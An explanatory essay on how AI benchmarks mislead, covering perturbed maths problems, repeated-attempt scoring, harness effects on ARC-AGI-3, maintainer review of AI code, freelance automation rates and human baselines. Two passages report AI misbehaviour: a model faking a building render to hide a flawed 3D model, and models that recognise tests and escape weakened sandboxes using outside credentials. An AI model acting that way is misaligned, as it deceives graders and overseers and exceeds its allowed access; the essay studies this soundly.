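Some versions of the questions add clauses. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that a single extra clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. The meaning of such a drop depends on the clause. An irrelevant clause doesn't change the reasoning required. Other versions add a condition that the model has to use, which makes the problem longer and harder, so people would probably score lower too. *Reason from Future* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, lost accuracy on the sets with one and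 two extra conditions and on the set with only new names and numbers. It treats all three drops as signs of fragile reasoning, but only the set with new names and numbers is a fair test of that, because the extra conditions make the other problems harder.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) argue in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that even that test has problems. They reran 20 of the 25 models, leaving out OpenAI's, and checked whether the drops were larger than chance would produce.

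The 5,000 variants make the results look more precise than they are. At 80% accuracy, 5,000 independent answers would have a standard error of 0.6 points. But the variants come from only 100 templates and are compared with only 100 original problems. If answers to problems from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the drop from originals to variants has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a drop of 5 points could be due to chance. Generating a million variants would barely reduce that error, because there would still be only 100 originals.

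Długosz and colleagues allowed for this with a model in which each template has its own difficulty:

log(P/(1 − P)) = uₜ + βv

P is the chance of a correct answer, uₜ is how easy template t is for the language model, v is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, and β is the effect of altering the problem. To see how much β depended on the choice of templates, the reanalysis redrew the 100 templates at random 2,000 times and refitted the formula each time. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. About one of the 20 would do so by chance, so the alterations probably affected some models, but far fewer than the original study implied.

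Nearly all the models did worse on the variants, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would score lower on the variants.

The originals do seem to have been easier in one respect. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained systematically larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said otherwise. They measured each problem's load of digits as

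γ = Σ log₁₀ n

where the sum runs over the whole numbers written as digits in the text. The baker problem has γ = log₁₀ 4 + log₁₀ 12, or about 1.7. With 40 trays of 120 rolls it would be 3.7. The reasoning is identical, but a model may slip in the multiplication. Adding γ to the formula accounted for half of the remaining significant effects.

The prompt also mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues had shown the models eight worked examples in GSM8K's usual style. Długosz and colleagues tried four new formats, which reworded the examples, split them under headings, or asked for a short program instead. Five of the eight affected models no longer showed a significant drop with any of these formats. Among the rest, some seemed to lose track of which number belonged to which object, and others had trouble with arithmetic or with solving a problem while keeping to a format.

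The reanalysis removes the support for a general conclusion about language models, but it does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. A test with 100 templates would usually miss a real drop of 2 or 3 points. All the models in the reanalysis are also old now.

#### Newer results

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* (August 2026) tested models on the same 100 problems with seven families of changes, each applied at increasing strength. The stronger models mostly handled changes of format and wording, which had caused errors in earlier models. They did much worse on questions that have no answer, especially those with an impossible premise. An invented example is a question that asks how many rolls are left after a baker makes 48 and sells 60. The right response is to point out the contradiction, but a model may subtract and report a number.

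This failure is serious, but it differs from the one Mirzadeh and colleagues described. Changing "baker" to "florist" leaves the task the same, whereas an impossible premise changes it, because the model now has to notice that the problem can't be solved. A model could reason perfectly about solvable problems and still assume that every question has an answer.

Larger numbers also seem to matter less than they used to. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared reasoning in words with methods in which the model writes a program and a computer runs it. A method that relied on a single program held up worst when names and numbers changed, which suggests that arithmetic was not the weak point. The model tested could already do grade-school arithmetic reliably in words, and when it misread a problem, the computer correctly carried out the wrong calculation.

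### Asking again

The two ways of scoring repeated attempts have standard names: pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance of success in all k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For a model with 97% accuracy, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right (pass@4) is above 99.999%, while the chance that all four are right (pass^4) is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. Which figure matters depends on whether anything can pick out the right attempt. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard three failed proofs and keep the fourth, so pass@4 is the relevant figure. If a model answers customers and nobody checks the answers, pass^4 is the relevant figure, because customers see every failure.

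The assumption that attempts are independent matters a lot here. Suppose two models both score 97% on 100 questions. One always fails the same three questions, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 97%. The other has a 3% chance of failing each question on every attempt, so its pass@4 is nearly 100% and its pass^4 is 89%. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would raise the second model's score to 99.7% but leave the first model's at 97%. But users of the first model can learn which questions to avoid.

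Real models fall between these extremes. METR's agents usually got the same result each time they repeated a task, so raising their single-run success rate to the fourth power would understate their consistency. The only reliable way to measure pass^k is to run each question several times.

A tester who has more than k runs of a question can use all of them to estimate pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed. If five of six runs succeed, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and 5 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method gives estimates that are too high on average.

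A pass^k score gives only a range for ordinary accuracy. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports, correctly on all five attempts. If the model failed the remaining questions every time, its average accuracy per attempt was 62.5%. If it failed each of them only once in five, its average was 92.5%. An analyst would want to know which, because rerunning the model can expose an occasional error but not one it makes every time.

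### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined repetition with altered questions. The benchmark, released by Google DeepMind in November, has 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a row of coffee mugs and must say how many in front have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models had to answer without web search or code.

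Humanity's First Exam groups its prompts into 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic. The main measure, family pass^4, credits a family only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

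The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Passing a family takes 16 correct answers, so a model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would pass only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The models did much better than that because their mistakes clustered in certain families, and they answered most of the others correctly every time. Their average is close to the 89% calculated above for four independent attempts only by coincidence.

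GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on family pass^4. If its errors had been independent, the second score would have been 70%. Its shortfall on family pass^4 amounts to about ten of the 136 families. The standard error of that score is about 2 points, so the exam cannot separate it from a model that does slightly better or worse. The differences are much larger further down the ranking, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%.

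All five leaders scored 100% on family pass@4, the more lenient measure, which requires success within four attempts. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1 for the weakest model, which nearly always found the answer in at least one attempt but seldom got through a whole family without an error. The models can mostly answer these questions, but not consistently.

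#### How the questions were chosen

These figures do not measure how often a model fails on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that models fail. They tried each candidate seed four times on each of five models from the first half of 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They also required that a failure by a leading model look absurd.

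The filter strongly favours questions that models are weak on. If every model on the panel had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors were independent, the question would have a 46% chance of staying in. At 99.9%, the chance would be 2%. If models nearly always answer people's ordinary questions correctly, most of those questions would never have reached the exam.

Suppose one in 50 of a person's questions resembles those in the exam, and the model fails 3% of these and 0.1% of the rest. The model would score 97% on the exam but answer 99.8% of the person's questions correctly. For someone else, the exam might overstate the model's accuracy. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and errors about positions, directions or paths in an image for 31%. Extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. A person who uses a model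 to read wiring diagrams could see far more failures than the average suggests.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows a distinction from software engineering between testing to find faults and testing to assess reliability. Engineers looking for faults should test where they expect to find them, but to estimate how often a system will fail, they have to sample from what its users will actually do, and may find fewer new faults as a result. Humanity's First Exam is a good test for finding faults. Google is running a competition alongside it, with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong, which will collect more questions for the same purpose.

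At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the 96% to 98% of the leading models. There is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%, because that would require people to answer all 16 questions in a family, and some of them would surely lose concentration.

### Changing the prompt

The wording and layout of a prompt can matter a great deal for some models and hardly at all for others. The differences given earlier were 76 points in an extreme case and 6 points on GPQA Diamond. Długosz and colleagues cite work in which swapping a separator or changing upper case to lower case drastically changed a model's output. They also cite evidence that strict rules for formatting the answer can make a model get the problem itself wrong. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* suggests that the stronger models of 2026 are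 less sensitive to layout, but its evidence comes from grade-school mathematics.

The usual standard error doesn't account for the choice of prompt. Suppose a score has a sampling error of 3 points from the choice of questions, and scores under different sensible prompts vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. A tester who uses a single prompt has a total error of √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 points, but will report 3. Averaging over four prompts reduces the total to 3.2 points. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the choice of questions, which averaging over prompts doesn't reduce.

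The prompt can also change the result of a robustness test, as it did for five of the models in the GSM-Symbolic study. A claim that a model can't handle altered questions therefore needs results from more than one prompt.

### Changing the harness: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games on a grid, built by the non-profit ARC Prize. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the median among the people who completed that level, rather than just counting solved games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, although people solved every game.

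In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the same model had proved open conjectures in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

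OpenAI then kept the reasoning between moves and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history instead of losing the start of it. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. The earlier figure of 7.8% is evidently for a different set of games, so the fair baseline for the 38.3% is 13.3%.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, answered that a harness may use general settings that any customer can switch on, but not software that was made to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Models from different companies may then run under different settings, which he considers tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

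ARC Prize now publishes two scores for each model, one with its standard harness and one with a provider adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The provider adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives the results for three OpenAI models. The GPT-6 Astra results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others are ARC Prize figures that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

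| Model | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | $5,500 | 98.2% | $1,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | $24,200 | 100.0% | $4,100 |

The 70.3% score measures how well GPT-6.2 Astra plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down, using the same interface as every other model. The 100% score measures how well it plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. The second score is more useful to a company that wants to use the model through OpenAI's own software. The first is more useful for comparing models from several companies, although identical conditions do not suit every model equally well. OpenAI trains its models to rely on retained reasoning, so a harness that discards it may lower their scores more than those of models that rely on it less.

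The results for GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort hint at this. With the adapter, scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. With the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the model did worse at low effort than with reasoning switched off (35.2%). One possible explanation is that the harness deletes plans the model makes in its private reasoning, whereas a model without private reasoning has to write its plans in its notes.

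Getting near 100% took both the better model and the better harness, though The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% score to the software. With similar memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, even on games that seem to have been easier for it. When both models used the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. A chart comparing 7.8% with 99.9% would therefore credit the model with a gain that came partly from the settings.

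ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. The model wrote map readers and planners, and for a maze with guards it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together. It doesn't compare them with the human baseline, because the people it tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

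ARC-AGI-3 is now too easy to rank the leading models when they run with the adapter, the setup that best matches how people use them. GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra score 1.8 points apart with the adapter and 15.4 points apart on the standard harness. The difficulty of a test therefore also depends on the harness.

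## Does a high score predict success in real work?

A company that reads that a coding agent solved 80% of the problems in a benchmark may expect it to fix about 80% of the company's own bugs. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that all evaluation involves predictions of this kind, because to call a system fit for its purpose is to expect it to do well enough on future tasks. The company's prediction depends on four premises:

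1. The test items represent the work.
2. The grader rewards what users value.
3. The agent has the same tools, budget and help at work as in the test.
4. The model behaves in use as it did in the test.

Each premise may be only partly true. Suppose 70% of the company's bugs resemble those in the benchmark, and the agent solves 80% of these but only 40% of the others. Its fixes would then pass automatic tests for 68% of the bugs. If the company's programmers accept 60% of the fixes that pass, the success rate drops to 41%. But the benchmark allowed a single attempt, whereas programmers can send a fix back with comments. If they accept half of the rejected fixes after revision, the rate rises to 54%.

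Benchmark builders seldom choose items in a way that gives reason to think the items represent real work. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% drew items at random from a defined range of tasks, and 28.5% consisted entirely of invented tasks. Only 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

Burden proposes reporting what a system can handle, as METR does with time horizons, instead of how often it succeeded. For mazes, this could be the size of the largest one the system solves reliably, a result that someone with a different mix of mazes can use. But the tester has to know what makes a task hard, and few people know that about office work.

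### Predicting one benchmark from another

People often choose a model by its scores on benchmarks that have little to do with their own work. This is more sensible than it sounds, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Factor models, which psychologists developed to study human abilities, explain such correlations by an unobserved ability that affects all the scores. With a single shared ability, the score of model i on benchmark j is

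sᵢⱼ = λⱼfᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here f is the model's level of the shared ability, λ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and e is everything else, including measurement error. If scores and abilities both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. If both loadings are 0.9, the correlation is 0.81, and scores on one benchmark account for about two-thirds of the variance in the other. If scores on the second benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, predictions from the first will still typically miss by about 9 points.

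The correlation is also much weaker among models of similar ability. If the models vary only a third as much in f, the correlation between the same two benchmarks falls from 0.81 to 0.32. Someone choosing between two leading models therefore learns less from an unrelated benchmark than they would expect from the correlation across all models.

A shared factor need not be an ability at all. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, the best readers tend to be the fastest runners, because older children do better at both. For language models, size can play the role of age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis, fitted factor models to results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, and got a dominant factor that seemed to stand for the number of parameters. The thesis proposes a model in which size influences several abilities, which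 in turn influence the scores. In simplified form, model i's level of ability k is

fᵢₖ = βₖ log(sizeᵢ) + uᵢₖ

where β is the effect of size and u is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain. The scores then depend on these abilities and on measurement error, as before. This removed the dominant factor. The estimated abilities also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a rival method, which compresses the scores into a few numbers without allowing for measurement error.

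A statistical model that accounts for language model size can show which tasks have correlated scores, but it can't show that a group of tasks depends on "reasoning" or whatever ability a researcher names the group after. It also can't separate two abilities that always rise together in the language models studied. A developer might later train one ability without the other, and predictions based on the old correlation would then be wrong.

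The thesis also argues that combining many flawed benchmarks should improve the estimate of an ability, by the law of large numbers. This averages out faults that differ from one benchmark to the next, such as wrong answer keys, but not faults they share. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% graded at least some answers by exact match, and only 13.0% used any human ratings. If users value qualities that automatic grading doesn't measure, many benchmarks can give similar results and still overstate how useful a model is.

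### Code that passes the tests

Programming is the easiest field in which to check whether graders give high scores to work that users value, because public projects have both automatic tests and maintainers, the people who decide whether a change is good enough to merge into the project.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each one without seeing the original programmer's tests, and passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read one attempt for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

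Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The finding that none was acceptable is weak evidence about the rate, because maintainers who would accept a third of such changes could easily reject all four. METR's staff were also not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

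METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, mixed with 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a change is bad.

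On average, the models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have merged their changes on only about 21%. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes in a control group, so METR divides the models' merge rate by 68% to adjust for the maintainers' strictness. The adjusted rate is about 31%, which leaves an average gap of about 24 points between tests and maintainers. The control group had only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and the gap could be anywhere from 18 to 30 points.

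METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the automatic tests. OpenAI found overly narrow tests in the same benchmark, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. METR checked 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. If such cases were much more common, the real gap would be smaller.

The models also had only one attempt each, while a human programmer normally revises a change after the maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Some rejections were only about style, which a better prompt might have fixed, but others were for code that failed to solve the problem or broke something else. METR told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

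The merge rate also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this result is fragile. The difference had a standard error of 5.5 points and mostly disappeared when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release. All five models are old, so the study is better evidence about what the tests miss than about what current models can do.

### FrontierCode

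A benchmark can also use the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding company Cognition did this with more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer listed the faults that would stop them merging a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Other solutions earn points for qualities such as readability.

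In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was correct, and most automatic tests would have accepted the change. But if someone later altered the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer counted this as a reason to refuse the change.

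FrontierCode grades with several methods. Conventional tests check whether the program works. The agent's own tests have to fail on the original code, since a test that passes on faulty code can't detect the fault. Another check limits which files the agent may change. A language model judges style, and one can also adapt the tests to the function names the agent chose. Task authors then test the grading by trying to pass with deliberately bad solutions and to fail with good ones.

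Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files, and 43% more faults lead to a score of zero. Many of the new criteria cover things the instructions don't mention. For example, if someone reports a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should fix both.

Scores fell and spread out. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Kimi K3 went from 44.2% to 17.7%. SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth among the eight models listed. Because the tasks also became longer and more varied, the comparison can't show whether weaker models lost more ground because they are careless about unstated requirements. According to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*, Anthropic reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with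 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

A score of 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the changes. The share of solutions without a serious fault must be at least as high as the score, because acceptable solutions can lose points for lesser flaws. If acceptable solutions earned 85% of the points on average, that share would be 58%.

FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply to people. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle faults in the original. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human changes they saw. A similar human baseline would make FrontierCode's scores easier to interpret. Cognition keeps the tasks private and also sells a coding agent, so outsiders have to trust its judgement about which faults matter.

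### The Remote Labor Index

Programming is a small part of the work people do on computers. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, animations, product designs, sound editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Three human evaluators compare the agent's version with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

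In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. These projects were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2% of the total value. Evaluators found 45.6% of all the agents' work to be of poor quality and 35.7% incomplete, including a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree about as often. However, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every project marked as a success, so the low success rate is probably right. As the agents improve, it will matter more how consistently people can judge work that is nearly good enough.

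By July 2026 the best rate was 16.1%, for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November, when Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, it reported a rate of 41.3% for that model at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, a rate of 41.3% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain the rise from 16.1%.

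Better harnesses can explain part of the improvement. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that for the July results a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for changes until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and the other models $50. The earlier agents had no critic, and many of their failures, such as corrupt files and missing parts, were ones a critic would catch. However, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reached only 8.3% and 6.3% with the same kind of critic, so the model mattered a great deal too.

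The July evaluation also tested whether AI could replace the human evaluators. The AI judges ranked the agents correctly but overstated their success rates, by about two and a half times for Opus 4.8 and almost three times for GPT-5.5. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was flawed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it to notice this, and current agents are bad at that. An automatic grader can therefore share the weaknesses of the agents it grades.

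#### From the rate to the money

With an automation rate of 41.3%, clients may save much less than 41.3% of their costs, because they also have to pay for the agent and check its work. Suppose a client tries the agent first for $50, spends $30 worth of time checking the result, and hires a freelancer if it is unusable. For a $200 project, the expected cost is 50 + 30 + 0.587 × 200, or about $197, so the client saves almost nothing. For a project at the average price of $633, the expected cost is $451, a saving of 29%, if the agent succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones.

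The projects also leave out much of the work that freelancers do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs done in a team, jobs whose results take time to appear, and jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring. The professionals who had done the work provided the briefs, which ensured that the briefs contained the necessary information. Real clients often don't know exactly what they want, and freelancers have to find out.

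The projects in the index are fixed, but demand changes as people use AI. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that clients are combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. An agent might eventually complete every project in the index while clients hire people for jobs that did not exist when Mazeika and colleagues compiled it.

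### Why tasks that are easy to check can mislead

Benchmark builders and developers who train models by reinforcement learning both prefer tasks that a program can grade. METR points out that models may therefore become better at tasks with automatic checks than at other work. If so, benchmarks overstate general ability because they use the kind of task that models were trained on most.

Tasks with good automatic tests also tend to have unusually clear instructions. Cognition gives an example from Terminal-Bench 4.0 in which the agent has to write a faster version of a software library. The prompt lists what the new version must do, what it can leave out, what the hidden tests will compare and how fast the program has to be. Employees rarely get instructions this detailed from a manager.

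Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on less tidy work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. In a similar earlier test by one of Epoch AI's researchers, the AI failed every task.

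A model can meet 65% of the criteria without completing any of the tasks. If a usable result must meet ten criteria, a model that meets six or seven every time will never produce one without help. But a colleague may be able to add what is missing much faster than starting from nothing. Partial credit is a better guide for someone who plans to work with the model, and a pass rate is better for someone who wants to hand over the task completely.

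In METR's 2025 study, none of the agent's changes was ready to merge, but METR estimated that a person could repair one in 42 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the original work. Starting from the agent's draft would then save over half an hour. This estimate is rough and probably optimistic, since the reviewers had the finished human solution and the agent's user would not. The user would also have to explain the task and find the faults.

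A test can understate a model's usefulness as well as overstate it. METR used a simple agent, made little effort to improve its performance, and gave it no feedback. Reminding it to write documentation would have taken a user a few seconds. AI-written code also may not have to meet every standard that people set for each other, because models read and search code faster than people do and may cope better with poor documentation.

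### What happens to output?

Field studies measure real work directly, so they don't need to infer performance from a test score. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects with and without AI. They were slower with AI, even though the best models of the time could solve about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Part of the slowdown came from repairing code that passed the tests but was not good enough to merge.

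Studies from 2026 show large gains in developers' activity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality held up, at least by that measure. But developers told to double their output can also split one change into two, and the study can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the order.

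According to a September 2026 report by MIT Sloan, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Even an AI that is excellent at coding may speed up releases much less than it speeds up coding. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If AI makes only the coding faster, by a factor of 2.8, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was. The team can then produce about 30% more releases in the same time. A benchmark of coding problems could therefore be a valid measure of coding and still give a wrong forecast of a company's output.

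Other explanations are possible. Some of the extra code may be worthless, or programmers may be putting more into each release instead of releasing more often. New ways of working also take time to produce results. Downloads depend on how much software people want, so they would be a poor measure of AI's ability even if every release were better than the last. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know where the extra code goes and how long each stage takes.

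### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in use as it did in the test, which is less certain for models that can tell when they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. In over 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping from a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it 3.1% of the time, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may be more careful in general, or only when it suspects a test. Stated suspicion doesn't prove that a model acts differently,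 and a model that says nothing may also have recognised the test. Anthropic therefore also reviews transcripts of the models' work inside the company and studies their internal workings. The problem is probably smaller for tests of ordinary ability than for tests of whether a model will break rules, because in ability tests the model has the same reason to do well as it has at work.

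## When does a score above the human level show an ability above it?

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. A model that scores above it did better than those people on those items. Whether the model has more of the target capability than people do depends on who was in the group, how hard they tried, and whether the model got points by means other than that capability.

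### Which humans?

Early claims that AI understood language better than people rested on benchmarks such as SuperGLUE, a collection of ten tasks about short texts. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined the source of the human scores in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* The best systems beat people on six of the ten tasks, but on almost all of them people had answered only a sample of the items. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test, and scored 89.0%. The best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. The human score has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

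Most of the people were crowd workers, who do small online jobs for a fee. Their pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others. Nobody reported the pay for MultiRC, a reading task where the best system led by 7.8 points. Some items also had wrong answer keys. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key marked "yes" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. A careful reader loses that point, while a system trained on many items from the same source may learn the habits of the people who wrote the key.

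The human score also depends on how testers combine people's answers. On some SuperGLUE tasks it was an average over individuals, and on others it was the majority answer of five workers. If five people each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent mistakes, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. A model that scores 90% is then above the human level by one method and below it by the other. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that nobody had good evidence of superhuman ability or had shown people to be better. The systems they studied are obsolete, but testers still make the same choices.

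In 2025, for example, about forty mathematicians and strong mathematics students competed against OpenAI's o4-mini on 23 problems from FrontierMath. They worked in eight teams for 4.5 hours, with internet access and cash prizes. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the model solved 22% of the problems and the average team 19%. Individual teams generally solved between 13% and 26%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. The model was above the average team, below the best team and far below the teams' combined result. The combined result overstates human ability because it gives people eight attempts to the model's one, but the average understates it because no team had experts in all the fields. Epoch AI put the human level between the two, at 20% to 30%.

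A small group of people can be enough for comparison with a model when the gap between their scores is large. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested three people on 85 visual puzzles, and they scored between 94% and 98%. The best model scored 10.6%, so a larger group would hardly have changed the conclusion. Showing that a model is slightly better than experts requires testing many more people.

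#### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets the present standard for reporting human baselines. It was written for tests of dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology, but most of it applies to any evaluation. A developer should report at least how many people took the test, their qualifications and scores, and the time and resources available to them. For full marks, the report should also cover recruitment, statistical uncertainty, incentives, the time people actually spent, and any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts.

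In their invented example, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 72%. A model that scored 70% would be above the average in that sample but not clearly above the average expert. Readers couldn't tell this from a model report that gave only the two scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from that spring with the standard and found that developers included many of the details inconsistently and left a few out.

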